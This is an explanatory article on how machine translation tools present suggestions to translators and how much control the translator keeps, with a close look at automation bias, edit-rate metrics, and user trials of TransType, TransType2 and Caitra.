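# Choosing among machine translation suggestions: interface design and human control

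## How translation software makes suggestions and what the user can do with them

Machine translation automatically converts text from one human language into another. Research on it began around 1950, and free services have been on the web for decades. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that more than a billion people use it and that 99.97 percent of them are not professional translators. Professionals mostly use it within a computer-assisted translation tool, which goes through a document piece by piece, suggests translations for each piece and leaves a person to decide what goes into the final text. The result depends on how good the suggestions are and how well the person can tell good ones from bad ones.

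Translation software shows and stores text in segments, usually one sentence each. A suggestion is any translation the software offers for all or part of a segment. Users override a suggestion when they reject it or replace it with their own wording.

### One sentence on the screen

Suppose a translator working on the leaflet for a German medicine reaches the sentence "Sie dürfen dieses Arzneimittel nicht zusammen mit Alkohol einnehmen", which warns against taking the medicine with alcohol. The tool first searches its translation memory, a database of earlier human translations, for similar segments. It finds the same warning about milk in an older leaflet, translated as "You may not take this medicine together with milk." Eight of the nine German words are the same, so the tool presents the pair as a near match, or "fuzzy match", gives it a percentage and marks the word that differs. Each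 tool has its own formula for the percentage. A person wrote the English, so the grammar is probably sound, but the translator has to change "milk" to "alcohol".

The tool also sends the segment to a machine translation system, which generates a new sentence. In this invented example, the system returns "You may take this medicine together with alcohol." The English is fluent, but the system has left out the "nicht" ("not"). An error that changes the meaning in a way that matters, such as this one or a wrong dose, is called a critical error.

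The translator can accept the machine's sentence, edit it by adding "not", edit the memory match instead, or clear the box and write a new translation. The tool saves whatever the translator confirms in the translation memory. If the translator confirms the faulty sentence, the tool will offer it as an exact match the next time the warning occurs, even in a different document, with the status of a human translation.

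Tools present these choices in different ways. In post-editing, the text box already contains the complete machine translation, and the user corrects it. If the user does nothing, the machine's sentence stays as it is.

In interactive translation, the software suggests how to continue what the translator has typed and revises the suggestion as they type. Researchers explored this method in the TransType and TransType2 systems. For example, if the translator types "You may", the software might suggest "take this medicine together with alcohol". If the translator then types "n", the suggestion changes to "not take this medicine together with alcohol". One keystroke fixes the error, but only if the translator already knows that the sentence needs a "not".

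A third design offers translation options, which are several candidates for a single word or phrase. For "Arzneimittel" the screen might list "medicine", "drug" and "medicinal product", and the person builds the sentence from such options. The research tool Caitra arranged them in a table. In this design "nicht" has its own entry, which at least keeps the negation visible. People also make their own lists of alternatives by running a text through two translation services. Several studies surveyed by Carpuat and colleagues found that readers understood a foreign text better when they had more than one machine translation of it.

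The suggestions a tool can offer depend on the kind of translation system behind it. Statistical systems, dominant until about 2016, used large collections of translated text to learn which phrases tend to correspond, then assembled each sentence from those phrases. They kept many scored candidates for every phrase, so a tool could show a table of options with little extra work, though the assembled sentences were often clumsy. Neural systems use one network that calculates how probable each next word is, given the source sentence and the translation so far. It can continue whatever the translator has typed and usually produces fluent text, but it has no phrase table to display.

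Large language models also predict the next word. They learn from text of all kinds and take instructions. A translator can give one a glossary and the brief, which says who will read the text and why, or ask for three versions of a sentence in different registers. Carpuat and colleagues argue that this flexibility can make translation a hidden step in a longer task, so that its reliability is even harder for the user to judge.

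### Speed, effort and quality

The usual measure of speed is throughput, the number of words a person translates in an hour. At the software company Autodesk, twelve professionals translated from English into four languages, partly unaided and partly by post-editing the output of a statistical system. Post-editing raised throughput by 74 percent on average, with large differences between translators. Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, compares this result with two other studies, from 2010 and 2011, that found no significant gain. This may be partly because their participants were trainees or new to post-editing, although a later comparison found novices and experienced post-editors about equally fast. All these figures come from statistical systems and are now out of date.

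Koponen follows the translation scholar Hans Krings, who divided the effort of correcting a translation into temporal (the time spent), technical (the insertions, deletions and moves) and cognitive (finding the errors and planning the corrections). In the medicine leaflet, the effort is nearly all cognitive. Typing "not" takes a second, but someone must first compare the English with the German and notice that the word is missing.

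Researchers cannot measure cognitive effort directly. They have asked post-editors to think aloud, which slows and changes the work, and have looked for signs of difficulty in eye movements and pauses between keystrokes. Counting edits is easier, but the count predicts editing time poorly, so a tool that saves typing may save little time. Correcting word order or mistranslated idioms is associated with longer editing times than changing word endings. Very short and very long sentences can both take longer than the number of edits would suggest. Post-editors also differ more in their time and keystrokes than in the number of changes they make to the text.

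The standard edit count is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) bases it on a simpler measure, the translation edit rate (TER). TER is the smallest number of edits that turns the machine's output into an existing human translation, the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference (or the average number if there are several references). Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a run of words of any length any distance. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit.

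TER counts legitimate differences in wording as errors. In an example from the paper, a fluent sentence whose only real fault is a missing "American" needs four edits against a 13-word reference, a rate of 31 percent. The other edits arise because it has "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia" and places "this week" differently. HTER removes most of this penalty. A fluent speaker makes as few changes to the output as possible until it reads well and has the meaning of the reference, and this edited version becomes the new reference. On 100 Arabic sentences translated by two pre-neural systems, the average rate was 49.6 percent under TER and 33.5 percent under HTER.

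Snover and colleagues kept the length of the original references as the divisor, so that annotators could not lower the score by writing long-winded corrections. Ordinary post-editing has no such references, and there the divisor is the length of the corrected text:

HTER = number of edits ÷ number of words in the corrected text

In the leaflet, the translator inserts "not" to get "You may not take this medicine together with alcohol." That is one edit in nine words and a full stop, so HTER is 1 ÷ 10, or 10 percent. If the machine had instead produced "You may not consume this drug along with alcohol", the translator might have followed the company's usual wording and changed "consume" to "take", "drug" to "medicine" and "along" to "together". Those three edits would give an HTER of 30 percent, three times that of the sentence that reversed the warning, even though the machine's wording was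 harmless.

When the edits come from translators at work, HTER also doesn't count the errors they overlook. If the translator misses the missing "not" and confirms the segment without edits, HTER is zero, the score of a perfect translation. This is consistent with the finding by Snover and colleagues that HTER agreed with human judgments of quality better than BLEU, an older automatic score based on matching word sequences, because over many sentences more edits generally mean a worse translation, and a rare critical error hardly changes the average.

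To find such errors, someone has to compare the translation with the source. Some human annotators rate each sentence on a scale, often with one score for fluency (how well it reads) and another for adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps). Others rank competing versions or count errors. In the widely used Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, annotators mark the faulty words, name the type of error and grade its severity, so one lost negation can outweigh a page of awkward phrasing.

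Whether post-edited or unaided translations come out better can depend on how quality is judged. In a 2009 experiment that Koponen reviews, judges gave post-edited sentences better marks than unaided translations for accuracy and slightly better ones for clarity, but worse marks for style. When the same judges picked their favourite version of each sentence, they mostly chose the unaided one. In Autodesk's trial, the company's own reviewers passed every text as fit to publish and marked more of the unaided sentences for correction. Texts of good average quality can still contain an occasional dangerous sentence, so a study of critical errors has to count those errors separately.

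### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Research on human factors, much of it about pilots and plant operators, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A person commits an error of commission by confirming a wrong translation, such as "You may take this medicine together with alcohol", because the machine produced it. An error of omission occurs when the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Some translation tools warn users with error highlights, which are coloured marks on words that the software predicts are wrong. The marks come from quality estimation, which automatically predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human reference. A translator who skips every unmarked sentence risks errors of omission.

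A missed error does not prove automation bias. Translators who work without suggestions also sometimes leave out a "not", and a person with weak German may check a suggestion carefully and still miss the error. To show the bias, an experiment needs a comparison, for instance between people who translate the same sentences with and without a faulty suggestion.

Readers can easily miss errors in a fluent machine translation, because a grammatical sentence gives them few cues that it is wrong. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers in the field, recognised this problem when machines still worked from dictionaries and hand-written rules. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he criticised colleagues who aimed at smooth text that would be right about 95 percent of the time, warning that its low quality would come in "a misleading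 and soothing disguise". He doubted that the machines of the day could produce such smooth text, but neural systems now do so routinely. Carpuat and colleagues review studies of lay users in which awkward language lowered trust in a translation more than wrong meaning did, even though wrong meaning can mislead people more.

In *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (1980), the computational linguist Martin Kay imagined a program that translates 90 percent of pronouns correctly. Unless the program can mark the 10 percent that are wrong, someone must check every pronoun, and finding and checking a pronoun takes more work than correcting it. The workload is therefore about the same whether the program is right 50 or 99 percent of the time. Errors also accumulate. If a passage requires seven decisions, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all seven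 are right is about 48 percent (0.9⁷).

Kay's proofreader examines everything, but a real one may stop doing so after a long run of correct sentences. Greater reliability then does save time, but the remaining errors get through. Other industries have the same problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may increase the difficulties with the human operator instead of removing them. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, reports similar difficulties in aviation, where taking people out of the decision can leave them complacent, too reliant on the machine and less aware of the situation.

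### Levels of automation and the division of labour

The best-known scale of how much a machine decides comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts alone. The table below uses the nine-level version that Sheridan published in 2014. The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the scale was not designed for translation.

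| Level | What the computer does | Counterpart in translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An empty text box |
| 2 | Suggests many alternatives | Translation options for each word or phrase |
| 3 | Ranks the alternatives | Translation options or memory matches, best first |
| 4 | Recommends one | Interactive translation: one proposed continuation |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Post-editing: a full sentence that counts once the person confirms it |
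| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Machine text that goes out at a deadline unless someone stops it |
| 7 | Acts and informs the person | A web page that appears in translation, with a notice |
| 8 | Acts and informs the person only on request | A translated page whose origin the reader can look up |
| 9 | Acts and ignores the person | Translation inside another program, with no notice and no way to refuse it |

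Levels 4 and 5 differ only slightly. An interactive tool also inserts its suggestion when the person presses a key, but a post-editor starts with the whole sentence already written. The scale does not measure whether the translator is paying attention. A translator who confirms fifty segments without reading them is using a tool designed for level 5, but the effect is close to level 7. Oversight means that a person can really notice a bad output, replace it and answer for the result. Besides a button to accept or reject suggestions, this requires time and knowledge of both languages.

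Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single scale from human control to automation because it implies that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions, so a good design can provide a lot of both, and points to work by the computer scientist Jeffrey Heer on automation that supports the user's control, with language translation among its examples. Interactive translation, for example, is highly automated because the software recomputes the rest of the sentence at every keystroke, but each keystroke is also an instruction from the translator. The single scale places it only a step away from post-editing.

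The question of how to divide the work is older than the scale. Bar-Hillel (1953) had already listed several partnerships, including one in which a post-editor turns the machine's rough output into connected text and another in which a person rearranges the source text before the machine translates it. By 1960 Bar-Hillel considered fully automatic translation of high quality unattainable, and said the decisive problem was to find the best region on the continuum of possible divisions of labour. He thought cheaper computing would keep shrinking the human share, but not to nothing. He wanted the machine to give the post-editor as many renderings as he could digest without confusion, and never to settle a doubtful word merely by choosing its most frequent translation. Kay went further and put the translator in charge from the start. His "translator's amanuensis" was to begin as a word processor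 with a dictionary and a record of the translator's earlier decisions. Machine translation would come later, as a command for a selected passage, and the translator could require the program to ask whenever it met a given kind of doubt, such as what a pronoun refers to. The answer would prevent the further errors that follow from a wrong guess, and the program could apply it to the rest of the text, whereas a post-editor has to make the same correction repeatedly. Experience would build up from the decisions that translator and program had reached together, with "the mechanical always deferring to the human". Kay returned to the subject in *It's still the proper place* (1997). Neither proposal was based on a trial. Bar-Hillel was asking for experiments, and Kay wrote in 1980 that the amanuensis did not exist and probably never would.

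## TransType and TransType2: suggestions that complete the translator's sentence

Kay wanted the translator's program to ask for help whenever it could not determine what the source text meant. Such interactive systems tended to ask about grammar, for instance whether a phrase belonged to the verb or to the noun before it. Many professional translators have no training in that sort of analysis, as Macklovitch, Nguyen and Lapalme (2005) point out in *Tracing Translations in the Making*. Foster, Isabelle and Plamondon (1996) proposed that the translator and the software interact through the translation itself. The translator presses one key to accept the software's continuation or types something else, and each character typed narrows down the sentences the translator could have in mind.

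A group at the University of Montreal began developing TransType, a research system, in the mid-1990s. TransType2, an EU-funded project that ran from 2002 to 2005, added laboratories in Germany and Spain and two translation agencies. *The contribution of end-users to the TransType2 project* (Macklovitch, 2004) describes how the agencies' translators helped to specify the system as well as test it. TransType showed a small menu of words and short phrases after each keystroke, while TransType2 could suggest the whole rest of the sentence. Both were statistical systems, so their results on speed are out of date. Later tools, from the Stanford interface to neural systems, still suggest text as the translator types.

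### A sentence in five keystrokes

*Efficient Search for Interactive Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Zens and Ney, 2003) illustrates the exchange with the German question "was hast du gesagt?", which the user wants to translate as "what did you say ?". The space before the question mark is there because the software treats the mark as a separate word.

| Round | Text so far | Software suggests | User's response |
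|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | what do you say ? | Accepts "what d", types "i" |
| 2 | what di | d you said ? | Accepts as far as "sa", types "y" |
| 3 | what did you say | ? | Accepts |

The user overrides the software twice, replacing "do" with "did" and "said" with "say". The whole sentence takes five keystrokes, three to accept text and two to type letters. Typing it without suggestions would take 19, including the spaces and a final return, so the keystroke ratio is 5 ÷ 19, or 26 percent. Och and colleagues picked the wrong suggestions by hand to show how corrections work, and expected the real system to get such a short sentence right at once.

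The ratio is optimistic because it leaves out the time the user spends reading and assumes that one key can accept any part of a suggestion.

### Finding a translation that starts with the user's words

An ordinary statistical system looks for the translation that is most probable given the source sentence, s. Barrachina, Bender and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Approaches to Computer-Assisted Translation*, split the translation into a prefix p, which is everything the user has typed or accepted so far, and a continuation c. The software then looks for

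best c = argmax Pr(c | s, p)

where "argmax" means the c that makes the probability highest. Because p is already fixed, the same c also gives the highest value of Pr(p, c | s), the probability of the whole sentence. In other words, the software finds the most probable translation among those that begin with what the user has typed. Developers can therefore keep their existing translation model and change only the search.

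In the example, "what do you say ?" is the most probable candidate at first. Typing "i" rules out every candidate with "do" as its second word, which leaves "what did you said ?" as the most probable. Typing "y" then rules that out too.

A full search took the system of Och and colleagues a few seconds per sentence, but a person who is typing needs an answer within a fraction of a second. They therefore ran the full search only once, when the user opened the sentence, and stored the promising candidates in a word graph, a network in which each link is a word with a probability and each route from start to finish is a possible translation. After a keystroke, the software only had to find the user's place in the graph and follow the best route from there. Larger graphs gave better suggestions but took longer to search. On Canadian parliamentary debates, the smallest graph took 0.002 seconds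 per suggestion and gave a keystroke ratio of 46 percent, while the largest took 0.556 seconds and lowered the ratio to 33 percent.

A graph holds only some of the possible translations, so a user will eventually type something that is not in it. The software then continues from the point in the graph whose words differ from the user's by the fewest edits. Suppose the user prefers "what have you said ?" and the graph has no route containing "have". When the user has typed "what have you", the nearest points are "what did you" and "what do you", each one word away. The software chooses the more probable one and may suggest "say ?", which is correct after "did" but not after "have". It leaves the user's words unchanged, but the continuation comes from a different sentence. Och and colleagues note that the suggestion may also repeat words the user has already typed.

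When the translator had typed only part of a word, one of the systems that Barrachina and colleagues describe looked for a word starting with those letters, first at the matching point in the graph, then anywhere in the graph, and finally in its whole vocabulary. If it found none, it treated the letters as a complete word. Another system normally translated the source from left to right because this was fast, but it allowed other word orders when matching the translator's prefix. Without that exception, it could not have continued a translation that began with words from the end of the source sentence.

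### The first trials: slower, but popular

The Montreal group tested TransType with translators in 2000 and 2001. Langlais, Loranger and Lapalme (2002), in *Translators at work with TRANSTYPE*, report that productivity fell by 35 percent in the first trial, which had ten participants, and by 17 percent in the second, which had nine and used an improved version.

In the second trial, the translators worked for five to eight minutes without suggestions, then for 15 to 20 minutes with them. They translated isolated English sentences from parliamentary debates into French. Average output fell from 93 to 77 characters a minute, and eight of the nine translators slowed down. The ninth, by far the slowest without help, went from 28 to 53. On a third text, nutrition advice for infants, the software also had a specially made glossary, yet output was 25 percent below the unaided rate. That text was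 unlike the material the system had been trained on, and the translators often began a phrase differently from the glossary entry, so the software could not offer it.

The sessions were too short to show what an experienced user could do. Excluding the first ten minutes of work with suggestions from the results reduced the loss from 17 to 10 percent. The translators also had no dictionary, and they always did the unaided part first.

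All but one of the participants in the two trials were enthusiastic about the idea. Two of the eight who answered a question about speed in 2001 thought the tool made them faster, but the logs did not confirm this. The developers were also optimistic, and Sauvé, Langlais and Lapalme (2001) called the approach "both unobtrusive and very useful" in *User Interface Aspects of a Translation Typing System*.

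In the logs, the translators took an average of 0.65 seconds between keystrokes when working unaided, and about 1.5 seconds to read and accept a suggestion. So accepting a suggestion of fewer than three letters took longer than typing it, yet 42 percent of those they accepted had fewer than four letters. They also ignored many good suggestions. Always taking the best one would have saved them 68 percent of the keystrokes, but they saved 31 percent. When they did not accept a suggestion, half the time they pressed the next key within 0.3 seconds, probably without having looked at it. One translator said that once he had an idea he carried on typing. Another typed "Santé Canada", the French name of the health ministry, letter by letter, although the menu offered the rest of it after the "S". The menu had "canada" with a small "c", however, so accepting it would have meant a correction.

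### When a suggestion is worth reading

Foster, Langlais and Lapalme (2002), in *User-Friendly Text Prediction for Translators*, used the logs of the second trial to build a model of when a suggestion helps. They measured everything in keystrokes, counting one keystroke as 304 milliseconds, the average when translators typed fast.

Suppose a suggestion has l characters, of which the first k match what the translator wants to write. Accepting it saves k keystrokes of typing. It costs one keystroke to accept and one to erase each of the l − k wrong characters, plus the reading time, R₁. A suggestion that the translator rejects costs only the time spent glancing at it, R₀, which is small because people often don't look. If a is the probability that the translator accepts, then

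benefit = a × [k − (l − k + 1) − R₁] − (1 − a) × R₀

Because k is unknown in advance, the software calculates this benefit for every possible k, weights each result by the probability of that k, and adds them. The acceptance probability a depends on how much of the suggestion is right. In the logs, it was very low when the wrong characters outnumbered the right ones, and rose quickly once they no longer did.

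In an example from the paper, the translator has typed "On va r" and wants to continue with "evenir aux choses sérieuses" ("return to serious matters"). The software suggests "evenir à", in which seven of the eight characters, counting the space, are right. Accepting it saves seven keystrokes, but pressing the accept key and erasing the "à" take two, and reading the suggestion takes the equivalent of 4.2, which leaves a gain of 0.8. Rejecting it loses 0.2. The model's estimated chance of acceptance is one in four, so the expected gain from this mostly correct suggestion is only 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.05 keystrokes.

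The same reasoning shows why a longer suggestion can be worse than a shorter one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator of the medicine leaflet has typed "Do not take this " and the software can offer either "medicine" (8 characters) or "medicine together with alcohol" (30 characters). The software estimates an 80 percent chance that the single word is right, but only a 5 percent chance for the longer string, because the sentence could end in many ways. Suppose also that the translator accepts a suggestion only if all of it is right. Reading and accepting the short suggestion takes as much effort as 4 keystrokes, and the long one 5, while passing over either takes 0.2.

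- "medicine": 0.80 × (8 − 1 − 4) − 0.20 × 0.2 = 2.36 keystrokes
- "medicine together with alcohol": 0.05 × (30 − 1 − 5) − 0.95 × 0.2 = 1.01 keystrokes

The long suggestion would save eight times as much if it were right, but it is usually wrong, and then the translator has to type even "medicine" by hand. It becomes the better choice once the software gives it about an 11 percent chance of being right.

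Foster and colleagues had the software find the most probable continuation of each length from one word to five and calculate the expected benefit of each. It then showed the best one, or nothing if none was worth the reading time. They tested this on about 5,000 sentences with a simulated translator who behaved as the model predicts. Always suggesting five words made the translator about 21 percent slower. Choosing the length by expected benefit saved about 10 percent, and nearly 13 percent after they corrected the system's probability estimates for long strings. For an imaginary user who reads instantly and accepts only useful suggestions, the saving was about 51 percent. With normal reading times it dropped to 16 percent, so reading time reduced the saving far more than any other factor.

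The simulation used the same model of the translator to choose the suggestions and to evaluate the result, which favored the method, so Foster and colleagues still had to test the method on real people.

### Five rounds of trials with TransType2

TransType2 had a much stronger translation engine than TransType. Based on simulations, Barrachina and colleagues estimated that it could cut the effort of typing a translation by as much as 80 percent, assuming the user already knows the exact wording and spends no time reading.

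Translators at Celer Soluciones in Madrid and Société Gamma in Ottawa tested the system in their own offices over the last 18 months of the project. Macklovitch reports the results in *TransType2*. The texts were English manuals for Xerox printers and copiers, which the Madrid translators put into Spanish and the Ottawa translators into French. In each round that counted, they also translated at least one text in the same editor with the suggestions switched off, as a baseline.

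The first two rounds were for training and preparation. Four translators took part in the third round and six in the fourth and fifth, though one of the six did not translate the baseline texts in the fifth. The table shows average speeds in words per hour.

| Round | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 767 | 788 |
| 4 | 835 | 1,112 |
| 5 | 928 near the start, 1,346 near the end | 996 |

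In round three, which lasted only five half-days, the translators tried one version of the tool that offered several short suggestions and another that offered a single complete sentence. They clearly preferred the complete sentence, because reading and comparing several suggestions took too long. Two of the four translators were faster on average with suggestions, and two were slower. Barrachina and colleagues had found in simulation that a choice of five suggestions reduced typing a little further, but they warned that the effort of choosing might cancel the gain.

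In round four, five of the six translators were between 30 and 55 percent faster with suggestions, the sixth was 6 percent slower, and the average gain was 32 percent. An independent reviser found no more errors in the assisted translations than in the unaided ones. The team then discovered that, by one count, 41 percent of the test sentences also appeared word for word in the system's training texts, because printer manuals contain so much repeated text. Without the repeated sentences, the average gain was 20 percent.

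For round five the team removed these overlaps. They also added a second unaided text near the end, because translators seemed to speed up over the ten days of a round and an early baseline alone might overstate the tool's benefit. Four of the five translators who did both unaided texts were 13 to 29 percent faster with suggestions than on the first unaided text. But they were far faster still on the second, and none of them was faster with suggestions than their average across the two.

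Practice may explain part of this, but the second baseline text was also unusually easy. Its sentences were shorter than those of any other text in the round, and 27 percent of them were repeated within the text. On the last text of the round, again with suggestions, four of the five slowed down, which practice alone would not explain. The trial could not separate the effect of practice from that of the easier text. Macklovitch puts the gain on non-repetitive text at 15 to 20 percent but cautions that only six people took part. Even that may be too high, since the 20 percent from round four rests on a single early baseline, when the translators may have been slower because they had practiced less.

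The tool did reduce physical effort. Macklovitch and colleagues report that one translator needed 6.65 keystrokes and mouse clicks per word without suggestions and 3.48 with them. Koponen's distinction between technical and cognitive effort suggests that nearly halving the number of actions would not reduce the time by as much.

The translators complained most about having to repeat corrections. When a sentence they had corrected came up again, the software made the same mistake, which an ordinary translation memory would have prevented. It also repeated mistakes in single words and phrases. "Why can't the system learn from my corrections?" they asked over and over. Och and colleagues had listed learning from the user's corrections among the main advantages of their prototype, but according to Macklovitch the engines in the trials could not do this during a session. The translators said they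 would not use the system unless this changed, even though it had made most of them faster in round four. They wanted a program that builds on decisions already made, as Kay had promised the amanuensis would.

### How much control the translator has

TransType added text only when the translator pressed a key, and it did not alter what the translator had written. TransType2 also let users set a minimum or maximum length for suggestions, see them only on request, or delay them until the user had stopped typing for a few seconds. Barrachina and colleagues thought users needed such settings to feel that the system was assisting them "rather than the other way around".

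The search rule preserves the translator's words, including any mistakes, because it treats them as correct. If the translator of the leaflet types or accepts "You may take", the software considers only sentences that begin that way, so it can no longer suggest "not" before "take". Later suggestions may not reveal that the sentence now contradicts the German. Foster and colleagues list an implicit check against errors as one benefit of suggestions. Here, that check works only if the software suggests "not" before the translator enters "take", and the translator reads the suggestion.

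The length of the suggestions also affects who composes the sentence. With TransType's short menus, the translators typed about 70 percent of the text. Even so, most of them felt that the tool made their translations worse by interrupting their thinking and drawing them towards literal renderings. With the complete sentences that they preferred in TransType2, the work could effectively become post-editing. In a log that Macklovitch and colleagues print, the source sentence is an instruction to close the "transfer station" and refers to a section with the same term in its title. The software suggested a 19-word French sentence that used "module" in one place and "station" in the other. The translator accepted all of it after five seconds, corrected a capital letter, paused for ten seconds, and then changed "module" to "station". The translator was clearly still checking after accepting the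 suggestion, so a count of accepted suggestions is a poor measure of how carefully a person has read them.

There is little evidence on errors. Langlais and colleagues did not grade the translations from the 2001 trial. The reviser's verdict in round four of TransType2 is more reassuring, but it concerns printer manuals translated by experienced professionals, with a system that had already seen many of the sentences. None of these trials included deliberately faulty suggestions, so they cannot show how often a translator would have missed a dropped negation.

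## Caitra: choosing from a table of word and phrase translations

The translators in TransType2 disliked having to compare several ways of finishing a sentence. Caitra, which Philipp Koehn developed at the University of Edinburgh, instead lists translation options under each word or short phrase of the source sentence. *A Web-Based Interactive Computer Aided Translation Tool* (Koehn, 2009) mentions the options "wonderful", "beautiful", "magnificent" and "great" for the French "magnifique". The user can click on an option to add it to the text box, or just glance at the list and type.

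Caitra had two other aids, and users could switch off any they found distracting. One predicted how the sentence would continue, as TransType did, but showed only a few words at a time. The other supported post-editing with a display above the text box that compared the user's version with the machine's. Koehn thought this might alert users who had dropped or added something by mistake. But the display doesn't check either version against the source. In the medicine leaflet, where the machine translation omits the "not", it would mark a correctly inserted "not" as a change and show nothing if the translator left the error alone.

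### Where the options come from

Caitra ran on Moses, an open-source statistical translation system, and took its options from the Moses phrase table. To build the table, software matches the words in each sentence with those in its translation, then records the phrases, their translations and how often each translation occurred. Because the process is automatic, the table also contains mistakes. One entry gave "Committee" as a translation of the name Newman. This can happen if, say, a sentence mentions a committee headed by someone called Newman and the software matches the wrong words.

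Most users would notice "Committee" under a person's name, but other bad entries are harder to spot. Suppose the software had once paired the German "nicht zusammen" ("not together") with "together" alone. The table for the leaflet might then offer "together" for the whole phrase, and a user who clicked on it would lose the "not".

Caitra shows up to ten rows of options, ranked and coloured by score. It can't simply rank them by their own probability, because a phrase of several words is usually less probable than a single word. The score therefore also takes account of the rest of the sentence. Moses works with costs, where a higher cost means a less probable wording, and the score amounts to

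extra cost = cost of the option + estimated cost of the rest − estimated cost of the whole sentence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lowest-cost translation of the leaflet's warning has a total cost of 20. Translating "dieses Arzneimittel" as "this medicine" has a cost of 4 and the rest of the sentence has a cost of 16, so the extra cost is zero. Translating only "Arzneimittel" as "medicine" has a cost of 3, but the rest, which now includes "dieses", has a cost of 17.5, so the extra cost is 0.5. "Drug" has a cost of 4, so its extra cost is 1.5. "This medicine" therefore comes first, although its own cost is higher than that of "medicine".

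Caitra ranks the options by how often a translation occurred in the training text and how common the resulting word sequence is in English. An option near the top is therefore one that earlier translators often used in other documents. The ranking doesn't take into account who will read this text or which term the client prefers. If the company's glossary requires "medicinal product" and that option is in the sixth row, a translator in a hurry may take "medicine" from the first. Caitra leaves the decision to the user, as Bar-Hillel had wanted, but puts the statistically most likely wording in the most prominent place. Koehn did not show the same options in different orders, which would be necessary to measure how strongly their position influences translators.

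### Ten people, five conditions

Koehn and Haddow (2009), in *Interactive Assistance to Human Translators using Statistical Machine Translation Methods*, tested Caitra on ten people who translated French newspaper articles into English. Five were native French speakers studying in an English-speaking country, and five were native English speakers with university-level French. All were university students or staff, and Koehn (2009), in *A process study of computer-aided translation*, calls them non-professional translators. They worked online when they chose over two weeks, for a fixed fee, which gave them a reason to work quickly.

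The 194 sentences formed five blocks of about 40. Each participant translated one block without help and each of the other four with a different kind of assistance. In every condition, one native speaker of each language translated each block, so all five conditions covered the same texts. Judges fluent in both languages saw each French sentence in context with all ten translations on one screen. They marked a translation as correct only if it was fully fluent and had the same meaning as the source.

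| Condition | Seconds per French word | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 4.4 | 47% |
| Post-editing | 2.7 | 55% |
| Options | 3.7 | 51% |
| Prediction | 3.2 | 54% |
| Prediction and options | 3.3 | 53% |

On average, people translated faster and better with every kind of help. Post-editing cut translation time by 39 percent, and options cut it by 16 percent. Adding options to prediction brought no further gain.

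Most of the average saving with options came from two of the slowest participants, L1b and L2a, who each saved more than three seconds a word and together accounted for over 90 percent of the group's total saving. The other eight saved less than a tenth of a second a word on average, and four of them were slower with options than without help. With post-editing, all ten were faster, and the same eight saved about 1.25 seconds a word. Eight of the ten were both faster and more accurate with post-editing than without help, compared with only four of the ten with options.

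The gain in quality from options is also uncertain. Each condition produced 388 translations, two of each sentence. If the verdicts were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. They are not independent, so this is a rough guide. By this estimate, the 4-point gain from options over unassisted work could easily be chance, while the 8-point gain from post-editing is more convincing.

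The judges were harsh, accepting only half of all the translations. In evaluations of machine translation with the same measure, judges accepted 85 to 90 percent of human reference translations. Koehn and Haddow questioned some of the harsh judges and concluded that they had rejected sentences for sounding "funny". The judges also saw ten versions at once, which may have tempted them to pass the better half and fail the rest. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the conditions than as error rates. They also don't count critical errors separately.

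Participants' opinions did not match the results. The seven who returned a questionnaire rated the helpfulness of each type of assistance from 1 to 5, on average giving post-editing 2.9, options 3.7, prediction 3.9 and the combination 4.6. Five of them thought they had been most accurate with the combination, and only one chose post-editing, which had the highest share of correct translations. Some complained that the options, especially those for prepositions, were often wrong and confusing.

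### Who used the suggestions

Caitra logged every keystroke and click, so Koehn and Haddow could trace each character of a finished translation to its origin. The table below compares L1b, a native French speaker and the slowest participant when translating without help, with L2e, a native English speaker and one of the best. "From the software" means characters from a clicked option, an accepted prediction or the machine translation in the text box.

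| Condition | L1b: seconds per word, correct | L1b: from the software | L2e: seconds per word, correct | L2e: from the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 7.7, 35% | – | 2.8, 68% | – |
| Post-editing | 4.5, 48% | 81% | 2.6, 79% | 79% |
| Options | 4.5, 55% | 40% | 3.5, 59% | 22% |
| Prediction | 2.7, 61% | 85% | 2.8, 64% | 38% |
| Prediction and options | 4.8, 41% | 77% | 3.0, 66% | 0% |

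L1b used all the aids and gained from each. Without help, she spent nearly two seconds per word in pauses of more than a minute, which Koehn and Haddow interpret as a sign that she was stuck on a difficult problem. Options reduced this time to 0.7 seconds per word, and prediction reduced it to 0.09. The software seems to have supplied words she would otherwise have had to search for.

However, L1b was slower and less accurate with both aids than with prediction alone. When she had both, 44 percent of her characters came from options and 33 percent from predictions. Comparing the two sources may have slowed her down, but the texts also differed. The group averaged 3.9 seconds a word on the block she translated with both aids and 3.2 on the block she translated with prediction alone. That could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

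When both aids were available, L2e typed every character herself and worked at about her unassisted speed. Koehn and Haddow attribute her lack of progress to her limited use of the aids. She may have ignored them because she already knew what she wanted to write, as some TransType users did. But she made good use of the machine translation when it was already in the text box. Per word, post-editing saved her more than a second of typing but added 0.65 seconds in pauses of 6 to 60 seconds, so she spent much of the saved time reading or thinking. The judges accepted more of her sentences from post-editing than from any other condition.

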